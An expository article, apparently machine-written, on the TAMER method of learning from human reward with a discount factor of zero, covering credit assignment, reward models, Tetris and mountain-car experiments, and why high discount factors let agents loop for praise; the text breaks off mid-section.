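# Learning from Human Reward with a Discount Factor of Zero: Reasons, Costs and Alternatives

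## Reward, discount factors and the trainer's signal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, its reward, and it gradually changes its behavior to collect more. Usually a programmer writes a rule in advance that gives, for example, a point for winning the game or a penalty for every second that passes. In a smaller line of research, a person instead watches the agent and supplies the reward live, often by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. This signal is called human reward. People have used it to teach programs to play Tetris and to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen.

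Anyone who builds an agent that learns from human reward must decide how much later rewards should count relative to immediate ones. The discount factor, γ (gamma), sets this weight. It lies between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by γ. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same however late it comes, while at γ = 0, only the reward for the current action counts. TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method that the computer scientists W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, uses γ = 0. Its agent takes whichever action has the highest predicted human reward and ignores any reward that might follow from later actions. This choice looks strange because reinforcement learning is largely concerned with how actions affect later rewards.

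### A corridor and two keys

An agent starts on square 1 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The goal is square 5, and at each step the agent moves one square left or right. A human trainer watches on a screen and has two keys, one worth +1 and the other −1. We assume for now that the trainer is unusually consistent and presses +1 after every step to the right and −1 after every step to the left.

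The agent's state is the situation it is in, here the number of its square. Its actions are left and right. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the obvious one here is "always go right". A Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards, γ and a starting point.

The quantity that a reinforcement learner normally tries to maximize is the return, the discounted sum of all reward from now on:

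return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current action, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects four rewards of +1. With γ = 0.9 its return from square 1 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729, or about 3.44. With γ = 1 it is 4, and with γ = 0 it is 1.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite when the task never ends, if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. For example, a reward of +1 on every step forever adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and to 100 at γ = 0.99. Discounting also favors earlier rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

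Three further quantities build on the return. The state value V is the return the agent can expect from a state if it follows a given policy. The action value Q is the return it can expect if it first takes a particular action and follows the policy from then on. The advantage of an action is Q minus V, which is how much more or less return the agent can expect if it takes that action first instead of doing what the policy prescribes.

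On square 3, with the policy "always go right" and γ = 0.9, two steps remain, so V is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Going right has the same value, since the policy does that anyway, and its advantage is 0. Going left gives a reward of −1 and puts the agent on square 2, where V is 2.71. Its Q is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 2.71, about 1.44, and its advantage is −0.46. Q is positive even though the trainer has just punished the action, because the praise on the way back outweighs the punishment, so left can be recognized as a mistake only by comparing it with right.

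The same square looks quite different at other settings of γ:

| γ | V of square 3 | Q of going right | Q of going left | Advantage of going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.44 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

At γ = 0 the values are just the trainer's key presses, and the error is as plain as it can be. At γ = 1 it has vanished: stepping back costs one point, and covering the same ground again earns the point back. (An advantage always refers to some policy. The "optimal advantage" compares an action with the best policy there is, which at γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 is the straight walk, so here the numbers coincide.)

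With a different reward, a larger γ can be the clearer guide. Murphy works through nearly the same corridor, with three ordinary squares, an exit at either end, and a single reward of 1 for entering the exit that counts as the goal. At γ = 0, only the square next to the goal offers any guidance, because both actions are worth 0 on the other two. At γ = 1, both actions on the middle square are worth 1, because the agent can eventually reach the goal whichever way it starts. At γ = 0.9, the direct way is worth 0.9 and the detour about 0.73, so the agent takes the shortest path. How far ahead an agent needs to look therefore depends on when the reward arrives. A γ of 0 suits praise for every good step, but a single reward at the end requires a higher γ.

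### What the person sends, and what the person wants

Real trainers give less tidy feedback than the trainer in the corridor example. *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) describes experiments in which people trained a simulated robot in a small maze by pressing "/" for +1 and "z" for −1. They did not know these values and were told only that faster pressing meant stronger feedback and that the agent could cope with small delays. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), people could use the mouse to drag a bar to any value between −1 and +1 while a character named Sophie learned to bake a cake.

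Sophie's trainers could also attach a reward to a particular object, and 15 of the 18 praised an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. This praise makes sense as a hint about what to pick up next, not as a comment on what Sophie had just done, but the learning algorithm could not use it as a hint. The rate of feedback also rose over the first three quarters of the session as people came to see that it had an effect. Human reward is therefore not the fixed function of state and action that the standard theory assumes. TAMER and its relatives handle this with a reward model, Ĥ, which is a continually updated prediction of the human reward for each action in each state.

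The trainer has a goal that the agent cannot see. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, therefore distinguish the learning objective from task performance. The learning objective is what the designer has built the agent to maximize, such as the discounted sum of predicted human reward. Task performance is how well the agent does what the trainer wants. A Tetris trainer might want as many cleared lines as possible, or might want the blocks piled up on the far right, but in either case the agent receives only the trainer's key presses.

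With a coded reward, the designer can make the two agree. One common rule for tasks with a goal gives −1 for every step except the one that reaches the goal, which gets 0. In the corridor, with γ = 1, the straight walk then returns −3 and a walk with one step back returns −5, so the agent that maximizes its return is also the fastest. Under the tidy trainer's key presses, by contrast, an agent with γ = 1 can move back and forth between squares 2 and 3 any number of times and still get a return of 4, provided that it eventually reaches the goal. It has then done perfectly by its learning objective, although the trainer would say it had done badly. If the trainer doesn't press "bad" for some of the backward steps, moving back and forth increases the return, which is the underlying problem with a high γ.

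Whether a task ends at the goal also affects which rewards count toward an action. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, and no later reward counts toward the actions before it. The terminal state may be a success or a failure. In Sophie's kitchen, for example, putting the eggs in the oven was a "disaster" that brought a reward of −1 and restarted the trial. A continuing task has no end, so all later reward counts toward earlier actions, discounted by γ.

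The trainer may not be able to tell an episodic task from a continuing one, because in both versions of the corridor the agent enters the goal and reappears on square 1. If the task is episodic, the final step from square 4 is worth only the +1 it earns. If the task is continuing, the praise on later laps also counts, and at γ = 0.9 the same step is worth 10. For a fully myopic agent, one with γ = 0, the step is worth 1 in either case, so the agent behaves the same in both.

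### From steps to seconds

A discount factor applies per step, and a step can be any length of time. A reward t seconds away is weighted by γ raised to the power t/d, where d is the step length in seconds. We therefore need to know d as well as γ to judge how far ahead in time an agent looks.

In *Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues trained the controller of a simulated artificial arm with key presses worth +0.5 and −0.5. They set γ to 0.99, and the controller chose a new action every 5 milliseconds. One second was therefore 200 steps, and reward that far away kept only about 13% of its weight (0.99 to the power 200 is about 0.134). Knox and Stone's maze ran at about 800 milliseconds a step, so one second was 1.25 steps, and with the same γ, reward one second away would keep about 99% of its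 weight.

Murphy's rule of thumb is that an agent with a discount factor of γ looks ahead on the order of 1/(1 − γ) steps. With steps of a tenth of a second and γ = 0.95, that is 20 steps, or two seconds. With γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps, or half a second for the arm and 80 seconds for the maze. A designer would have to set γ to about 0.2 in the maze to make reward fade as fast per second as it did for the arm.

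The shortest route through the maze took 19 steps, or about 15 seconds. When the agent chooses its first step, a key press for the last step keeps 0.83 of its weight at γ = 0.99 and 0.15 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.7 it keeps less than 0.002, so reward at the goal has practically no effect on that first choice.

### The settings that early systems used

When a programmer writes the reward, γ is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone surveyed earlier work on human reward and found lower values in almost all of it. Isbell and colleagues (2006) placed an agent in a text-based online social world, where users rewarded and punished it. Suay and Chernova (2011) and León and colleagues (2011) taught robots in continuing tasks. The survey's two episodic tasks were the simulated kitchen used by Thomaz and Breazeal (2008), for which Thomaz and colleagues had already chosen a γ of 0.75, and a task used by Tenorio-Gonzalez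 and colleagues (2010).

| System | Kind of task | γ per step | Weight of reward five steps later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isbell and colleagues (2006) | continuing | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) | episodic | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Suay and Chernova (2011) | continuing | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) | episodic | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| León and colleagues (2011) | continuing | 0.9 | 0.59 |
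| Pilarski and colleagues (2011) | continuing | 0.99, with 5 ms steps | 0.95 |
| TAMER (2009) | makes no difference | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had pointed out the pattern before. It was hard to notice, since Knox and Stone learned three of the values only by writing to the researchers involved.

The seven values are limited evidence. The two values of 0.9 are at the lower edge of ordinary practice. The survey converts γ into seconds only for the arm, where the conversion shows how misleading γ alone can be. A common choice among designers isn't necessarily sound, since some may have tried several values and kept the one that worked, while others may have copied someone else's. Still, 0.7 and 0.75 are low by any standard and come from separate groups with quite different tasks, and TAMER's zero is the lowest possible value. That zero also remained part of how the method was defined. More than a decade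 after the first TAMER paper, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) still distinguishes the original method, with γ at 0, from a later variant named VI-TAMER, which adds a planning step and sets γ close to 1.

The choice of γ matters more in learning from human reward than in ordinary reinforcement learning because the designer has little else to adjust. Knox and Stone point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that the trainer determines the reward function, while the designer chooses γ. Designers can instruct trainers, and trainers adapt to the agent. Knox and Stone still argue that γ should fit the reward people naturally give, since some combinations of person and algorithm may not work even after instruction and practice.

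Trainers in the maze were told to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible" in whatever way they chose. One trainer might praise every step in the right direction. Another might give praise only when the robot reached the water, and an agent with γ = 0 would then learn almost nothing about the squares along the way. The designer has to choose γ, which sets how far ahead the agent looks, before knowing which kind of trainer will supply the reward.

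## Building a learner that values only the praise for the current step

Knox and Stone (2008) set γ to 0 in *TAMER* because they assumed that a trainer who judges an action has already considered where it will lead. The agent can then maximize immediate reward and leave the long-run thinking to the trainer.

*Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) illustrates the idea with checkers. A coded reward in checkers is usually 0 for every move until the game ends, so the learner has to work out which earlier moves decided the result. A person watching the game can press "bad" straight after a move that loses no piece but will lead to trouble later. The press comes within a second or so and reflects the trainer's judgment about the rest of the game, so the trainer has already done the long-run credit assignment, which is the hardest part of ordinary reinforcement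 learning.

If people do judge actions in this way, the agent gains nothing by adding up their praise over several steps. The trainer's rewards already rank the actions in each state, and the agent only needs to choose the highest-ranked one. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore called it "unnecessary extra computation" to run an ordinary reinforcement learner on human reward. They did not yet suggest that summing the rewards could do harm.

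The argument depends on the premise that human signals are long-run verdicts, which Knox and colleagues listed among several conjectures they had not tested. There is separate evidence on whether that premise is true. The inventors of TAMER also did not think that trainers were reliable. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes human reward as rich in information but flawed, since people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. It considers coded reward flawless because that reward defines good behavior, but says it carries little information.

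At every time step, the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the previous step. If so, it divides credit for the press among the actions that may have prompted it and adjusts the reward model Ĥ. It then computes Ĥ for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest value.

### Matching a key press to an action

In a slow task, it is simple to match feedback to the step it judges. The Tetris agent placed less than one piece per second, so trainers had time to respond to each placement before the next. The 2008 version allowed one extra turn for the response, which meant the agent could repeat a bad move once before the first "bad" took effect.

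Mountain car, a standard test problem, runs much faster. A simulated car sits in a valley between two hills and has to reach the top of one. Its engine is too weak to climb directly, so it must roll back and forth to build up speed. The agent chose an action about every 150 milliseconds, so it had already taken others by the time a trainer reacted to one.

Knox and Stone dealt with this by estimating, for each recent step, the probability that the trainer meant the press for that step. This probability is the step's delay credit. Let p(x) be the probability density of a delay of x seconds between an action and the response to it. A step that began b seconds before the press and ended e seconds before it then receives

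credit = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from x = e to x = b.

The credits of all recent steps add up to 1. For mountain car, Knox and Stone assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay occurred. The lower limit came from psychological measurements of how quickly people can search a display and press a button. Since the window is 0.4 seconds wide, a step's credit is the time it spends inside the window divided by 0.4. For a press that falls exactly at the end of a step, the calculation is:

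| Step, newest first | Time before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.15 s | 0 s | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The newest step gets no credit because the trainer could not have reacted to it yet. If the press comes halfway through a step, the window overlaps four earlier steps, which receive 0.0625, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.1875 of the credit.

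Delay credit gives the agent no foresight. It assigns each press to the actions that probably prompted it, going back at most 0.6 seconds. By contrast, a γ above 0 would give an action a share of the praise that the trainer later gives to other actions. When a trainer praises the car for reaching the top, delay credit assigns that praise to the last few pushes of the engine and none to the swing that built up the speed several seconds earlier.

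The method treats each press as a response to a single step. This is sometimes wrong, as when a trainer approves of a whole swing, but Knox and Stone expected it to do little harm because the credit is spread over several steps anyway. The shape of p(x) is also a guess. Knox and colleagues had proposed a lopsided curve with a long tail, fitted roughly to the reaction-time data, and suggested adjusting it to each trainer. Later systems kept the flat window but widened it. Knox, Stone and Breazeal used a window of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds for a wheeled robot named Nexi in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*.

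In 2008 Knox and Stone had earlier suggested using eligibility traces for fast tasks. This standard method gives the most recent action the most credit and older actions exponentially less. It would have fitted human reaction times less well, because in mountain car the most credit would have gone to the latest step, which the trainer had not yet had time to judge.

### Learning to predict the trainer

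The next job is regression, which means fitting a function that predicts a number from examples. Here the number is the human reward, and the examples are the actions the trainer has responded to. In its simplest form Ĥ is linear. The program describes a state and an action by a list of numbers called features, f, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

Ĥ(s, a) = w · f(s, a) = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

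Learning consists of changing the weights. When a press of value h arrives, the program first averages the features of the recent steps according to their credits c, then compares its prediction with the press, and finally moves the weights a little way toward a better prediction:

F = c₁f(step 1) + c₂f(step 2) + …

error = h − w · F

new w = w + α × error × F

The step size α is a small positive number that sets how far each press moves the weights.

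Suppose a car has two features, one equal to 1 when it accelerates right and the other equal to 1 when it accelerates left. Both weights start at 0, and α is 0.1. When the trainer presses +1, the car's last four steps, newest first, are left, left, right and right. With the credits from the table, F is 0.75 for right and 0.25 for left. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1, and the weights become 0.075 for right and 0.025 for left. Accelerating left has received some credit that the trainer probably did not intend, but accelerating right has the larger weight, as it should. If the trainer gives another +1 after the same sequence, the prediction is 0.0625 and the error falls to 0.9375.

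The real features were richer. In mountain car, each one responded to a small region of positions and speeds. In Tetris, they included the height of each column, the differences between neighboring columns and the number of holes (empty cells with a block somewhere above them). The Tetris program described each possible placement by how much it would change these numbers, so it had to calculate the resulting board. Even a fully myopic agent can therefore look one step ahead at the board, but it ignores the reward for later placements.

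The features have to describe the action as well as the state. When Knox and colleagues modeled human reward as a function of the state alone, the agent learned almost nothing. They attribute this to the trainer having to give rewards that rank all the states correctly, which is hopeless in a large task. With actions included, the trainer's rewards only have to rank the best action highest in each state.

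TAMER was unusual in having a separate model of the trainer's reward, Ĥ. The earlier agents in the simulated kitchen and the online social world fed people's rewards directly into a standard learning algorithm. With Ĥ, the agent can keep acting on the trainer's preferences after the trainer has left. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts TAMER among the first papers with an approach similar to the one developers now use to train language models on human judgments.

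### Silence and changing standards

A trainer leaves many of the agent's actions without a response, so the program needs a rule for them. The 2008 and 2009 versions make no update when the trainer presses nothing. A silent trainer may have looked away, or may have stopped responding because the agent already does what the trainer wants.

Treating silence as a reward of 0 would be risky in the second case. Suppose the action with the highest predicted reward in some state is at 0.8 and the runner-up is at 0.3. With α = 0.1 and one feature for each action, every silent step would cut the top action's prediction by a tenth. After ten silent steps it would be 0.28, and the agent would switch to the worse action even though the trainer had never objected to the better one.

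Not every later version kept the rule. In VI-TAMER, every step starts with a label of 0, and each press adds its shares to the labels of the recent steps. Knox and Stone then train the model on all the steps, including those that received nothing. Anyone comparing results across TAMER papers should check which rule each agent followed.

Recent presses should count more than old ones because trainers may change their standards. Knox and colleagues give the example of teaching a dog to touch a colored circle on a wall. The owner first rewards the dog for approaching the wall, then only for touching it, and later only for touching it higher up. An agent that gave all rewards equal weight would keep learning from praise for behavior that no longer satisfies the trainer.

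The update rule takes care of this without any extra machinery. For a single feature equal to 1, it reduces to

new w = (1 − α) × w + α × h

so each new press shrinks the influence of all earlier ones. At α = 0.1, a press that lies 20 updates back has about 12% of the influence of the newest. This fading applies to old feedback and has nothing to do with γ.

In 2009 there was little evidence that trainers' standards shift. Knox and colleagues cite the agent in the online social world, which received less feedback over time even as it learned what its users preferred. Rising standards could explain the decline, but so could users losing interest. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) still assumes that a trainer's criteria change during a session, and converts scores into comparisons between moments close together in time.

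### Why the agent can always take its favorite action

A greedy learner always takes the action it currently rates highest. Ordinary reinforcement learners usually also need some random actions, because otherwise they may never discover that an untried action is better. TAMER mostly omits them because the trainer can steer the agent away from a poor choice.

Suppose α = 0.1, each action has one feature, and the agent predicts a reward of 0.5 for one action and 0 for an untried alternative. The trainer decides the first action is wrong and presses −1 each time the agent takes it. The prediction falls to 0.35, then to about 0.22 and 0.09, and after the fourth press it is slightly below 0, so the agent tries the alternative. At the start of training, when all predictions are 0, a single −1 is enough to make the agent switch.

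Knox and Stone found that greedy choice gave enough exploration in both of their tasks. They made an exception for actions that the trainer does not know about or cannot judge, because the trainer cannot steer the agent toward them. A trainer who keeps praising a decent action will also keep the agent from finding an excellent one. Greedy choice therefore suits a trainer who can recognize good behavior and is willing to punish the rest.

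### From reinforcement learning to supervised learning

With Ĥ as the source of reward, the action value Q is

Q(s, a) = Ĥ(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state)

At γ = 0 the second term disappears, so the action-value function Q(s, a) equals the reward function Ĥ(s, a). The learner only has to fit Ĥ by regression.

At γ = 0, this is a supervised learning problem, in which a program learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The input is a state and an action, and the label is the trainer's press. The label may be noisy or late, but it comes from outside the program. At a higher γ, most algorithms have to build their own targets from their current estimates of later values, so errors in one estimate spread to others.

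Knox and Stone point out that designers can draw on a much larger body of work for supervised learning, including methods for choosing models and features. For instance, a designer can compare two models by checking how well each predicts key presses held back from its training. Correct values at a high γ are harder to check because they depend on everything the agent will do afterward.

The agent also needs less computation. It doesn't have to plan, and once it has Ĥ, it needs to know how actions change the world only if the features depend on that, as they do in Tetris. VI-TAMER must keep passing changes in Ĥ from each state to its neighbors. In the small maze with 30 states, it updated each state's value about 40 times during every 800-millisecond step, for a total of roughly 1,200 updates per action. A TAMER agent compares four predictions, one for each direction, and a new key press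 can affect its next choice.

Ĥ can be inaccurate and still produce the right behavior, because only the ranking of the actions within a state matters. A trainer who gives +3 for the better action and +1 for the worse one teaches the same policy as a trainer who gives +1 and −1. This helps when training is short, since a few small updates may never bring Ĥ close to the trainer's rewards. At a higher γ the amounts matter too, because the agent adds them up along its path, so two trainers who rank the actions the same way can produce different behavior.

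Almost any regression method can be used to predict human reward. Nexi averaged the feedback from similar earlier situations. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) kept the same greedy rule but used a deep neural network to learn the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. It trained the image-processing layers before any person gave feedback and then reused stored feedback several times, both ordinary techniques in supervised learning. After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents played better than people, and often better than their own trainers.

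What the designer saves, the trainer partly has to supply by guiding the agent along the way.

### Nine trainers and a game of Tetris

Knox and Stone first tried the method on Tetris, using a board 10 cells wide and 20 high. For each piece, the agent chose a final position from a list of legal placements. Five of the nine trainers knew artificial intelligence well, and the other four had no background in computer science. They all gave feedback with two keys, and none knew which features or learning method the agent used. Each trainer practiced on two agents before training a third, and the results come from that third agent.

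By the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for programs that had learned without a trainer:

| Method | Mean lines in game 3 | Mean lines at peak | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
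| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

The first column overstates TAMER's advantage. The last three methods gather experience for 100 or 500 games before they change their behavior at all, so they were almost certain to score 0 in game 3. Relational reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. Its developers also tried a version that cleared about 42 lines in its third game, but they rejected it because it had lost its skill by the fifth. Even in this comparison, TAMER learned faster, and its trainers needed no programming.

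The later columns show that the agents remained far from good play. The genetic algorithm and the cross-entropy method cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. Both are forms of policy search, which tries out whole policies over many games and keeps those that score best. Most TAMER trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. One agent later cleared 809 lines in a single game, which Knox and Stone attributed to a lucky sequence of pieces.

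A short horizon alone does not explain the gap. The cross-entropy agent also scored placements with a linear combination of Tetris features much like TAMER's. If the score reflects how good a placement is in the long run, choosing the highest-scoring placement works very well, as the argument for γ = 0 requires. The TAMER agents evidently did not learn such good scores. Knox and Stone suspected that the agents' small, fixed-size updates were a cause, and also thought that a linear model might be able to express a good policy but not a trainer's rewards. They tested neither explanation.

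### Nineteen trainers and a car in a valley

In mountain car, 19 people each trained three agents for 20 episodes, where an episode is one attempt to reach the top. Knox and Stone treated the first agent as practice and combined the results from the other two. They measured performance by the number of steps the car took, a measure the trainers knew about but the agents did not use.

Knox and Stone compared TAMER with Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that works well on this problem. Sarsa(λ) used the same kind of features as TAMER and learned from a coded reward of −1 per step. They tuned one version, Sarsa-3, to perform as well as possible over the first 3 episodes and another, Sarsa-20, over the first 20. They changed one setting at a time, kept the best value and repeated this at least fifty times, so the baselines were strong.

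On average, the TAMER agents beat Sarsa-3 throughout. They beat Sarsa-20 for the first five episodes, after which the two were about equal. Over the whole run, they needed fewer steps than either version of Sarsa. Results varied a good deal by trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than Sarsa-20. The four trainers without a background in computer science did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better.

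Mountain car is a good test for a fully myopic agent because the car often has to move away from its goal. With the coded reward, an agent with γ = 0 would learn nothing useful, since every step that does not reach the top gets the same penalty. The human trainers could praise a backward swing because they understood what it was for. So, at least in this task, enough of them considered long-term effects when giving immediate feedback for the method to work.

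The advantage was mainly speed. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, note that many agents that learn from coded reward overtake TAMER agents given enough episodes. TAMER's early lead may matter more than the final score for a robot that can break or a task with no coded reward, but it matters much less in a simulator that can run thousands of games overnight.

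The two experiments show that ordinary people can quickly train a fully myopic agent, but not that 0 is a better discount factor than any other. Every TAMER agent used γ = 0, and the programs it was compared with learned from coded reward, so the comparisons changed both the source of the reward and the learning method. An agent that added up the same people's praise over future steps might have done better, worse or equally well. Testing this required keeping the human reward and varying γ. Knox and Stone later did so using logs of the mountain-car sessions, with reward models from all 19 trainers.

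## Testing whether praise can be added up over time

An agent next to its goal may be able to earn more praise by walking away and coming back than by finishing. At γ = 0 this makes no difference, because the agent compares only the praise for its next step. At a high γ, the prospect of further praise can keep it away from the goal forever. How often this happens depends on how people use the two keys. Knox and Stone tested for this first with the stored mountain-car models and then with live trainers.

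### A loop that earns praise

In the corridor, the tidy trainer punished each backward step as strongly as they praised each forward step. A milder trainer might give +1 for a step forward and only −0.5 for a step back. The task is episodic and ends at square 5.

From square 4, the agent can finish and earn 1. It can also step back to square 3 for −0.5, return to square 4 for +1, and repeat this forever. Its return is then

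−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

Each round trip is worth −0.5 + γ when it starts. Each starts two steps after the previous one, so its value is discounted by a further factor of γ². Avoiding the goal is worth more than finishing when the discounted sum of all the round trips exceeds 1. This requires γ² + γ > 1.5, or γ above about 0.823.

A harsher trainer could prevent the dodging. By the same calculation, finishing is the better choice if the penalty for each backward step is greater than γ² + γ − 1.

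| γ | Return from finishing | Return from dodging forever | Punishment that a backward step needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | none |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.39 | more than 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2.11 | more than 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 24.6 | more than 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | more than 1 |

The trainer could also praise the final step more. At γ = 0.99, the praise for reaching the goal would have to exceed about 24.6, so if each key press gives +1, the trainer would have to press the key 25 times for that one step. At γ = 1, no amount of praise is enough, because the agent gains half a point on every round trip and can repeat the trip indefinitely.

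A loop like this, which the agent can repeat for a total human reward above zero, is a positive circuit. Almost every task offers loops. A robot, for example, can walk in circles or push against a wall without moving. Knox and Stone argued in 2012 that because people tend to praise more than they punish, at least one of these loops is likely to have a positive total. Researchers who write coded rewards already knew about the general problem, but nobody had connected it to human reward or to the difference between episodic and continuing tasks.

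At γ = 1, if the agent can reach any loop with positive total reward, the best policy never finishes the task. Below 1, finishing is better only if the discounted praise on the way to the goal adds up to more than the loop is worth. A loop that averages r points per step is worth roughly r/(1 − γ), so one that averages half a point is worth about 50 at γ = 0.99 and about 5 at γ = 0.9.

### What a little extra kindness does

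A kinder trainer, who adds a constant c to every reward, can also keep an agent from reaching its goal.

In a continuing task with γ below 1, the return of every policy rises by the same amount:

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

The best policy therefore remains the best. In an episodic task, the constant counts only until the task ends. A path that ends after n steps gains

c + γc + … + γⁿ⁻¹c = c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

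When γ is above 0, a positive c produces a gain that grows with n, which favors longer paths, while a negative c favors shorter ones. At γ = 0, every action gains c regardless of path length, so the agent's choices stay the same.

The tidy trainer gives +1 for a forward step and −1 for a backward one. At γ = 0.99, an agent on square 4 gets 1 for finishing and about −0.5 for dodging forever, so it finishes. If the trainer adds 0.25 to every reward, a forward step earns 1.25 and a backward step −0.75. Finishing is then worth 1.25 and dodging 24.5, so the agent avoids the goal, even though the trainer still praises every forward step and punishes every backward one, with the same difference of 2 between them. In a continuing version of the corridor, the change would have added 25 to the value of both choices, and the agent would have kept finishing.

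The difference arises because the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episodic task ends, so any positive reward implies that continuing is better than finishing. A person who presses "good" for a decent step probably doesn't mean that.

The same thing can happen in one kind of imitation learning, where a program instead of a person compares the agent's actions with an expert's and rewards the agent for similarity. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that if this reward is never negative, the agent may loop to collect more of it instead of finishing its task.

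When a program learns from comparisons, a judge sees two clips of behavior of the same length and picks the better one, and the program learns a score for each action that explains the choices. Adding a constant to every score changes both clips' totals equally, so the data cannot show what the constant should be. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, used this setting to test directly whether circuits decide how an agent behaves. They learned scores from simulated judges in 90 small grid worlds, then compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action at each step with one that maximized the sum of the scores at γ = 1.

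They predicted that the sign of the best loop's total would determine which agent did better. If any loop has a positive total, the agent that adds up scores should never end the task, which is good only when continuing is correct. If every loop has a negative total, that agent should always end the task, which is good only when ending is correct. The two agents performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of those. In the other two, both agents were close to perfect. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, but the judges were simulated, so it doesn't show how often real people create loops with positive totals.

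### How generous trainers are

Thomaz and colleagues report that 69.8% of the rewards people gave Sophie in the simulated kitchen were positive. Even in the first quarter of the session, when Sophie performed worst, 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards. This counts against what the researchers first suspected, that people gave more praise simply because Sophie was improving.

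Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons why people gave more praise than punishment. People may have wanted to encourage the character, Sophie, and several said in interviews that they expected it to learn better from positive feedback. They may also have given up on punishment because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. If that were the only reason, a more responsive agent should receive a more even mix of praise and punishment.

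TAMER agents are more responsive, and their trainers were at least as generous with praise. Knox and Stone added up the positive and negative reward from 27 people who had trained agents to play Tetris and the 19 who had trained them on mountain car. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Good performance does not explain this either, because eight of the Tetris trainers gave more praise than punishment even though their agents could not clear ten lines in a game, and often not even one.

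However, a trainer can create a positive circuit without being generous overall. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train cartoon dogs to follow a path into a house without walking through the garden. Each person saw 24 single moves, which covered every possible move on a grid of nine tiles, and responded to each with a slider from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). One six-step loop led up the path, down through the garden and back to the start. The rewards around this loop had a positive total for 36 of the 39 people, and the average total was +1.20.

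*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), a longer account of the experiment, reports that responses averaged −0.03, or practically zero. Even so, when the researchers calculated the best policy for each person's rewards at γ = 0.99, 38 of the 39 policies sent the dog around some loop. One group of 16 people typically praised any step onto a path tile, even a step away from the house. A dog that adds up those rewards can keep earning praise just by pacing up and down the path.

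These 39 people judged isolated moves and never saw a dog exploit a loop. Experience with one learner reduces the problem somewhat. When 37 others trained a single dog over eight simulated days, they gave smaller rewards for correct steps as it improved. On the last day the dog walked the six-step loop, and 24 of the 37 still gave it a positive total reward. But the dog's improvement was scripted, so the trainers could not see what their rewards would have taught it.

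### Nineteen stored reward models

For their first experiment, Knox and Stone reused the logs of the mountain-car sessions. They took the third agent that each of the 19 people had trained, fitted a reward model to its 20 episodes, and froze the model. They then trained a form of Sarsa(λ) that could also search up to three steps ahead, using each frozen model at 15 values of γ between 0 and 1. Each run lasted 4,000 episodes, and an episode stopped after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top.

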